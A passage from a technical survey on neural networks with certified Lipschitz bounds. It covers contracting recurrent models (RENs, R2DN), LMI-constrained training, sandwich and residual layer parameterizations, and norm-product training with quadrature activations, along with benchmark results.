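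Contraction involves products of the unknown model and the unknown certificate, such as $A^\top PA$. To remove these products, Manchester and colleagues multiply the state equation by an invertible matrix $E$ and use $F = EA$, $G = EB_1$, $\tilde C = \Lambda C_1$ and $\tilde D = \Lambda D_{11}$ as the unknowns. The condition for contraction becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} E+E^\top-P & -F & -G \\ -F^\top & P & -\tilde C^\top \\ -G^\top & -\tilde C & 2\Lambda-\tilde D-\tilde D^\top \end{bmatrix} \succ 0 .$$

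Its lower-right block is the condition for a unique solution, so every model that satisfies the inequality is also well defined.

We can parameterize the model so that this inequality always holds, which means training does not have to enforce it. For any square matrix $X$ of the right size and a small $\varepsilon > 0$, the matrix $H = X^\top X+\varepsilon I$ is positive definite. We set the matrix in the inequality equal to $H$ and read $P$, $F$, $G$ and $\tilde C$ from its blocks. The diagonal blocks then determine $E$ and $\tilde D$ up to a skew-symmetric part, which we can choose freely. Dividing out $E$ and $\Lambda$ recovers the original weights. Standard gradient methods can therefore change $X$ without restriction, and every model they produce during training contracts.

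### Properties of whole output sequences

Revay and colleagues also build in properties of the outputs. They choose matrices $Q$, $S$ and $R$, with $Q \preceq 0$, and guarantee that any two runs satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N}\begin{bmatrix} \Delta y_t \\ \Delta u_t \end{bmatrix}^\top\begin{bmatrix} Q & S^\top \\ S & R \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} \Delta y_t \\ \Delta u_t \end{bmatrix} \;\ge\; -d(x_0,x_0') \quad\text{for every } N ,$$

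where $d$ is non-negative and is zero when the initial states are equal. This is an incremental integral quadratic constraint. It has the same form as the constraint on a feed-forward network but applies to a sum over time. The table shows its main special cases for equal initial states.

| Property | $Q$ | $S$ | $R$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental gain at most $\gamma$ | $-I/\gamma$ | $0$ | $\gamma I$ | $\sum\lVert\Delta y_t\rVert^2 \le \gamma^2\sum\lVert\Delta u_t\rVert^2$ |
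| Input passivity | $0$ | $I$ | $-2\nu I$ | $\sum\Delta y_t^\top\Delta u_t \ge \nu\sum\lVert\Delta u_t\rVert^2$ |
| Output passivity | $-2\nu I$ | $I$ | $0$ | $\sum\Delta y_t^\top\Delta u_t \ge \nu\sum\lVert\Delta y_t\rVert^2$ |

Robotics engineers use passivity to keep a robot stable while it touches other objects. Manchester and colleagues tested RENs on vibration data from an F-16 aircraft and found that they combined accuracy and robustness better than standard recurrent networks and long short-term memory networks, a widely used recurrent design.

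### R2DN

Solving an equilibrium layer at every step is slow, so *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) sets $D_{11} = 0$ and replaces the single layer of activations with any deep network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The model's linear part has state $x$, sends a signal $v$ to the network and receives the network's output $w$.

The guarantee is a small-gain argument. The free parameters are matrices $X$, $J$, $Z$ and $C_1$ of suitable sizes, from which the construction computes

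$$H = X^\top X+\varepsilon I+\begin{bmatrix} C_1^\top C_1 & 0 \\ 0 & ZZ^\top \end{bmatrix}, \qquad E = \tfrac12\big(H_{11}+H_{22}+J-J^\top\big),$$

$$A = E^{-1}H_{21}, \qquad B_1 = E^{-1}Z .$$

With $V(\Delta x) = \Delta x^\top E^\top H_{22}^{-1}E\,\Delta x$, two runs with the same input then satisfy

$$V(\Delta x_{t+1}) \;\le\; V(\Delta x_t) - \lVert\Delta v_t\rVert^2 + \lVert\Delta w_t\rVert^2 ,$$

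and the inequality is strict unless $\Delta x_t = 0$. Since the network cannot increase distances, $\lVert\Delta w_t\rVert \le \lVert\Delta v_t\rVert$ and $V$ decreases.

A model with one state shows how the construction keeps the loop stable. Suppose $X^\top X$ has rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore. With $C_1 = Z = 1$, the formulas give $A = B_1 = 0.4$, so each step multiplies the difference between two trajectories by at most 0.8. Increasing both $C_1$ and $Z$ to 10 also increases $E$, and $A$ falls to 0.0099 and $B_1$ to 0.0985. The largest possible factor is then $0.0099+10\cdot0.0985$, or about 0.995, which is still below 1.

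The small-gain test was too weak for the scalar system at the start of this section, which raises the question of whether R2DN excludes such systems. Barbara and colleagues argue that the restriction is milder than it looks, because training adjusts the linear part and the network together. The scalar system supports this. If $\phi$ is a ReLU, then $\phi(x) = \tfrac12(x+|x|)$, and we can rewrite the system as

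$$x_{t+1} = 0.05\,x_t-0.45\,|x_t|+u_t .$$

The absolute value has Lipschitz constant 1, and the gains now add up to 0.5, the exact contraction factor. The same system passes or fails the small-gain test depending on how we divide it into a linear part and a network.

Barbara and colleagues extend the construction to guarantee a chosen incremental gain, but they must remove the direct linear path from the input to the output. They warn that this may limit the model when the required gain is small. Their experiments cover only contracting models with no prescribed gain.

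The experiments compare R2DNs and RENs of similar size on a graphics processor. The table gives the mean time to compute one step, except in the last two rows, which give the mean time to classify a whole image that the models process pixel by pixel.

| Task | REN | R2DN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling aircraft vibrations | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22 |
| Estimating a hidden state | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30 |
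| Feedback control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 46 |
| MNIST digits, pixels shuffled | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 15 |

The speed-up depends partly on the hardware. The RENs in this comparison have a triangular $D_{11}$, so the computer can solve the equilibrium layer one neuron at a time. A graphics processor does little to speed up this sequential work, but it can evaluate all the neurons in an R2DN layer at once.

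Accuracy was similar on most tasks. R2DNs were slightly worse on the aircraft data and CIFAR-10, and better at estimating the hidden state of a chemical reaction model. In a separate test, Barbara and colleagues fitted models of increasing size to a known function. As the fit improved, computing time rose much faster for RENs than for R2DNs. An $L$-layer network in an R2DN can also have about $\sqrt L$ times as many neurons as an equilibrium layer with the same number of parameters.

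## Train networks whose certified bound is small

Ordinary training does not penalise a large Lipschitz constant. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, falls whenever the correct score moves further above the others, so the weights tend to keep growing even after the network classifies every training image correctly. The loss depends only on the outputs at the training examples, whereas a global certificate must cover all inputs. In 2020, Pauli and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with 50 hidden neurons in the ordinary way and obtained a certified bound of 96.6. At that bound, an image with a score margin of 10 has a certified Euclidean radius of only 0.07.

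A certified bound cannot be smaller than the network's true constant, so lowering the bound past that point requires changing the network. One can add the matrix inequality to the training problem, or build the network from layers that satisfy it for any parameter values.

### The matrix inequality as a constraint

During training, the weights are unknown along with $\rho$ and $T$, so the LipSDP inequality for one hidden layer contains products of unknowns, $W_1^\top W_1$ and $TW_0$. Using the Schur complement in reverse removes the first product:

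$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W_0^\top T & 0 \\ TW_0 & -2T & W_1^\top \\ 0 & W_1 & -I \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

If we also fix $T$, the inequality is linear in $\rho$, $W_0$ and $W_1$, but only when $\alpha = 0$. A positive $\alpha$ adds the term $-2\alpha\beta\,W_0^\top TW_0$, which makes the set of allowed weights non-convex, so we have to use the wider interval $[0,1]$ for a leaky ReLU.

Pauli and colleagues keep two copies of the weights. The copy $W$ fits the data, and the copy $\bar W$ satisfies the matrix inequality. A method called ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers) pulls the copies together by working on the function

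$$\text{loss}(W) + \mu\rho + \langle Y,\,W-\bar W\rangle + \tfrac c2\lVert W-\bar W\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mu$ and $c$ are chosen constants and $Y$ is a matrix of correction terms. Each round has three steps:

1. Lower the function by gradient descent on $W$.
2. Minimise it over $\bar W$ and $\rho$ subject to the matrix inequality, which is a semidefinite program.
3. Add $c(W-\bar W)$ to $Y$, so that a persistent mismatch costs more in the next round.

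The certificate covers $\bar W$, so $\bar W$ is the copy to deploy. One can also fix $\rho$ in advance, so that $\bar W$ satisfies the chosen bound after every round. Because the loss is not convex, the rounds are not guaranteed to converge.

The table gives their MNIST results. A pooling layer first reduced the images to 14 by 14 pixels.

| Training | Test accuracy | Certified bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
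| Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| Penalty on squared weights | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 s |
| Matrix inequality | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

The matrix inequality reduced the bound by a factor of 11 for 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, but training took 45 times as long.

Fixing the multiplier $T$ can also loosen the certified bound or make certification impossible. For a single neuron $f(x) = w_1\phi(w_0x)$ with $T = t$, the smallest allowed value of $\rho$ is $w_0^2t^2/(2t-w_1^2)$. With $t = 1$ and $w_1 = 1$, the certified bound is $|w_0|$, which is exact for a ReLU. If training raises $w_1$ to 1.3, the bound becomes $1.80\,|w_0|$ instead of $1.3\,|w_0|$, and for $w_1$ above $\sqrt2$ the inequality has no solution, however large $\rho$ is. Training with a fixed multiplier therefore keeps the weights near values that suit that multiplier. Pauli and colleagues take $T$ from a LipSDP solution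 for an already trained network. They note that an extra step to update $T$ could make the method less conservative but slower.

### Free multipliers and larger networks

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) introduces Lip-Loop, a method that uses a change of variables to avoid fixing $T$. For slopes in $[0,1]$, it substitutes $\phi(v) = \tfrac12v+\tfrac12\psi(v)$, where the slopes of $\psi$ lie in $[-1,1]$. The constraint on $\psi$ is $\Delta v^\top T\Delta v - \Delta\psi^\top T\Delta\psi \ge 0$, which has no mixed term. After a Schur complement, the inequality is linear in $T^{-1}$ and in certain products of $T^{-1}$ with the rewritten weights, so the solver can choose all of them at once.

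The difficulty moves elsewhere. With one hidden layer and no biases, the rewritten network is

$$f(x) = \tfrac12W_1W_0x+\tfrac12W_1\psi(W_0x),$$

so its weights include the product $W_1W_0$. Matching them to an ordinary network is a non-convex problem, which Lip-Loop again handles with ADMM. The match holds only to within a tolerance, so the final weights need a separate LipSDP check.

Their second method, RS-LMI, is meant for large networks. It gives each layer its own condition, $W_k^\top W_k \preceq \tau_kI$, and multiplies the values $\sqrt{\tau_k}$. The resulting bound is only the norm product, although they present the method as a way to split LipSDP. To save time, RS-LMI tests each condition only on a random low-dimensional subspace and adds any violation to the loss as a penalty. A matrix can pass this test and still stretch some other direction by more than $\sqrt{\tau_k}$. The claim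 that the bound holds with high probability is also doubtful, because the subspace stays fixed while training adapts the weights to it. Computing the norms of the final weight matrices would show whether the conditions hold and would take little computation.

The table shows their results on MNIST.

| Training | Test accuracy | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 140.6 |
| Scheme of Pauli and colleagues | 96.3% | 13.2 |
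| Lip-Loop | 97.1% | 9.8 |
| RS-LMI | 97.8% | 10.3 |

On CIFAR-10, RS-LMI reached 83% accuracy with a reported bound of 13.6. It used 0.24 gigabytes of memory, while training with LipDiff used 60 gigabytes. On ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, RS-LMI trained an 18-layer network to 63% accuracy, but the reported bound was 65,464. Even if that bound is valid, a margin of 10 gives a radius of only about 0.0001.

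### Convex training of shallow networks

*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) makes the whole training step convex for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output. The method starts from a trained network and records which neurons are active on each training example. It then fixes these activation patterns, the outgoing weights and $T$. The output on the training data is then linear in the incoming weights, so the squared error is convex. Keeping the patterns requires only linear inequalities, and the LipSDP condition is an LMI.

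A solver finds the best incoming weights under these restrictions. The method then updates $T$ by running LipSDP on the new network, and repeats. Each round's starting network satisfies the restrictions, so the objective, the squared error plus a multiple of $\rho$, never increases. The final network may still be far from the best one, because the patterns never change.

Yin and Lesage-Landry tested their method on networks with 100 hidden neurons, using four public regression datasets and a synthetic one. Starting from networks trained with the ADMM scheme of Pauli and colleagues, the method lowered the objective by 3.7% to 7.5% on average, depending on the dataset. When they used a random half of the activation patterns instead, the result was worse than the starting network on every dataset, and the objective roughly doubled on two of them.

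### A layer that satisfies the inequality for all parameters

These methods all solve semidefinite programs during training or, like RS-LMI, approximate the constraint. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, report that earlier training methods of this kind become impractical at around 1,000 neurons. They instead write the weights as functions of free parameters, chosen so that the inequality always holds, much as recurrent equilibrium networks do. Their sandwich layer is

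$$h_{\text{out}} = \sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\phi\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B\,h_{\text{in}}+b\big), \qquad AA^\top+BB^\top = I ,$$

where $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries.

To see that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, compare two runs. Let $\Delta h$ be the change in the input and $\Delta w$ the change in the neurons' outputs, and write $q = \Psi\Delta w$. With the multiplier $T = \Psi^2$, the slope constraint is

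$$2\Delta w^\top\Psi^2\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B\Delta h-\Delta w\big) = 2\sqrt2\,q^\top B\Delta h-2\lVert q\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The squared change in the layer's output is $2q^\top AA^\top q$. Since $AA^\top = I-BB^\top$, this equals $2\lVert q\rVert^2-2\lVert B^\top q\rVert^2$. Subtracting both expressions from $\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$ leaves

$$\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2-2\sqrt2\,q^\top B\Delta h+2\lVert B^\top q\rVert^2 = \lVert\Delta h-\sqrt2\,B^\top q\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0 .$$

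This is the S-procedure with a perfect square as the remainder. The multiplier is part of the layer, and training adjusts it through $\Psi$. (Wang and Manchester print the multiplier as $\tfrac12\Psi^2$, which fits a different scaling of the first and last layers.)

It remains to produce $A$ and $B$ from free parameters. For any square matrix $X$ and any matrix $Y$ of suitable size, let $Z = X-X^\top+Y^\top Y$ and set

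$$A^\top = (I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z), \qquad B^\top = -2Y(I+Z)^{-1} .$$

This is the Cayley transform. The inverse exists because the symmetric part of $I+Z$ is $I+Y^\top Y$, which is positive definite. The condition $AA^\top+BB^\top = I$ follows from $Z+Z^\top = 2Y^\top Y$, which gives

$$(I-Z)^\top(I-Z)+4Y^\top Y = (I+Z)^\top(I+Z) .$$

Gradient descent can therefore update $X$, $Y$, $b$ and the logarithms of the entries of $\Psi$ without constraints, but each layer requires a matrix inverse.

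This layer can represent the absolute value exactly. With $\Psi = I$, $B = (1,-1)^\top/\sqrt2$, and $A^\top$ having rows $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(0,0)$, the first output is $\max(0,h)+\max(0,-h) = |h|$. The product of the norms of the layer's two weight matrices is 2, but the layer's certified bound is 1.

Stacking these layers gives an ordinary network, because the last matrix of one layer merges with the first matrix of the next:

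$$W_k = 2\,\Psi_k^{-1}B_kA_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1} .$$

Scaling the input and the output each by $\sqrt\gamma$ changes the certified bound from 1 to $\gamma$. Wang and Manchester prove that a network satisfies the LipSDP inequality for the bound $\gamma$ if and only if its weights can be written in this form. The construction therefore includes every network that LipSDP can certify at that bound, but it excludes networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most $\gamma$ if their LipSDP bound is larger. For $\gamma = 1$, it excludes the network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x) = x$, which has Lipschitz constant 1 but a LipSDP bound of 2.

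### Residual layers

A similar construction works for residual layers, which contain a skip connection. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, study the layer

$$h(x) = x-2WS^{-1}\phi(W^\top x+b),$$

with a diagonal matrix $S$ such that $W^\top W \preceq S$. If $r$ is the change in the activations and $\Delta v = W^\top\Delta x$, expanding the square gives

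$$\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert\Delta x\rVert^2-4\,r^\top S^{-1}(\Delta v-r) \;\le\; \lVert\Delta x\rVert^2 .$$

The multiplier is $2S^{-1}$. The Householder activation with unit vector $h$ is the special case with one ReLU, $W = -h$ and $S = 1$.

Several known designs differ only in $S$. Convex potential layers use $S = \lVert W\rVert^2I$. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) uses

$$S_{ii} = \sum_j\big|(W^\top W)_{ij}\big|\,\frac{q_j}{q_i},$$

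with trainable numbers $q_i > 0$. Almost-orthogonal layers use the same formula with all $q_i = 1$, but in a plain layer with the weight matrix $WS^{-1/2}$, whose norm is then at most 1.

The choice matters when neurons have weights of different sizes. For $W = \mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ without biases, the convex potential layer maps the second input to $x_2-0.02\max(0,x_2)$, so the second neuron has almost no effect. With all $q_i = 1$, the SLL maps it to $x_2-2\max(0,x_2) = -|x_2|$.

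Both papers report that their layers achieve higher certified accuracy on image classification than earlier layers. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proven safe radius of at least a given size. However, in October 2023 Araujo and colleagues added an erratum saying that an implementation error had made their original numbers inaccurate.

### Why the norm product can work in training

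Kuang and colleagues question whether training needs these constructions. They penalise the norm product directly, minimising the loss plus $\mu$ times that product. Every 200 steps they multiply $\mu$ by the ratio of the current norm product to the target, so $\mu$ grows while the bound exceeds the target.

A bound that is very loose for a given network can still be a good training constraint. Certifying a fixed network requires a bound that is tight for its particular weights, but in training it is enough that some good network has a small bound, because the optimiser can look for it. For example, the linear network $W_2W_1$ with $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ and $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,10)$ computes the identity but has a norm product of 100. Setting both matrices to $I$ gives the same function with a norm product of 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that for deep linear networks that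 compute the identity and have square weight matrices, minimising the norm product always makes the bound exact.

The bound can still be loose for ReLU networks. No ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent $|x|$ with a norm product below 2, so limiting the product to 1 excludes this function, which the sandwich layer allows. Kuang and colleagues therefore also replace the activation function. Their "quadrature" activation turns each pre-activation $v$ into the pair $(\cos v,\ \sin v)$, whose derivative has length 1 everywhere, so no neuron becomes inactive.

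It also makes biases unnecessary, because

$$w\sin(v+b) = (w\sin b)\cos v+(w\cos b)\sin v .$$

With biases, a network can compute $\sin x+\sin(x+\pi)$, which is always zero, even though the product of its weight norms is 2. In the quadrature form, both coefficients are zero, so the bound is zero too. The full version gives each neuron a trainable scale $\lambda$ and uses the pair $\lambda\cos(v/\lambda)$ and $\lambda\sin(v/\lambda)$, whose derivative also has length 1.

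### The comparison on MNIST

Kuang and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers of width 100 at ten target bounds between 10 and 100. The table shows the training cross-entropy at five of those bounds.

| Method | 10 | 16.7 | 21.5 | 46.4 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | $4.4\times10^{-4}$ | $4.2\times10^{-5}$ | $9.9\times10^{-6}$ | $8.0\times10^{-7}$ | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ |
| Almost-orthogonal | $1.7\times10^{-2}$ | $4.6\times10^{-3}$ | $2.1\times10^{-3}$ | $8.3\times10^{-5}$ | $5.5\times10^{-6}$ |
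| Convex potential | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | $3.6\times10^{-6}$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ |
| SLL | $4.0\times10^{-4}$ | $4.8\times10^{-5}$ | $2.6\times10^{-5}$ | $6.7\times10^{-6}$ | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ |
| Norm product, ReLU | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ | $3.2\times10^{-4}$ | $8.4\times10^{-5}$ | $9.3\times10^{-7}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ |
| Norm product, quadrature | $5.5\times10^{-4}$ | $3.7\times10^{-5}$ | $9.0\times10^{-6}$ | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ | $8.4\times10^{-9}$ |

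The quadrature network had the lowest loss at the seven largest bounds, and convex potential layers had the lowest at the three smallest. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and bound, so the differences in loss barely affected it.

They did not measure certified accuracy, but the losses give a rough estimate of the safe radii. For a confidently classified image, the cross-entropy is about $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin. At a bound of 100, this gives margins of about 18.6 for the quadrature network and 17.7 for the sandwich network, and safe radii of 0.131 and 0.125. A loss 2.5 times lower therefore increases the radius by about 5%. At a bound of 10, the radii are about 0.57 for convex potential layers and 0.53 for the quadrature network. The radii are by far the largest at the smallest bounds, where the quadrature network does not have the largest radius. These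 estimates use averaged losses on training images, so they cannot replace certified accuracy on test images.

The ReLU rows help separate the penalty's effect from the activation's. At a bound of 100, the ReLU network with the norm-product penalty had a lower loss than the sandwich network. The sandwich form can represent every ReLU network of the same size whose norm product is within the bound, so its best possible loss cannot be higher, and the sandwich network must have been harder to optimise in this experiment. At a bound of 10, the ReLU network's loss was six times the quadrature network's, so the activation matters a great deal when the bound is small.

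In a second experiment, Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it, with a Lipschitz bound of 1. With 8 to 128 numbers, the quadrature network's error was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. None of the other networks improved on it by more than 1%. However, the bound of 1 holds in a weighted norm that each network learned, and they did not limit how far that norm may differ from the Euclidean one, so the Euclidean bound could be much larger than 1.

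Kuang and colleagues also searched the autoencoders for pairs of inputs with a large ratio of output to input distance. For the quadrature networks, whose certified bounds were just below 1, they found ratios between 0.52 and 0.76. The norm product was therefore at most 1.9 times the true Lipschitz constant in the learned norm.
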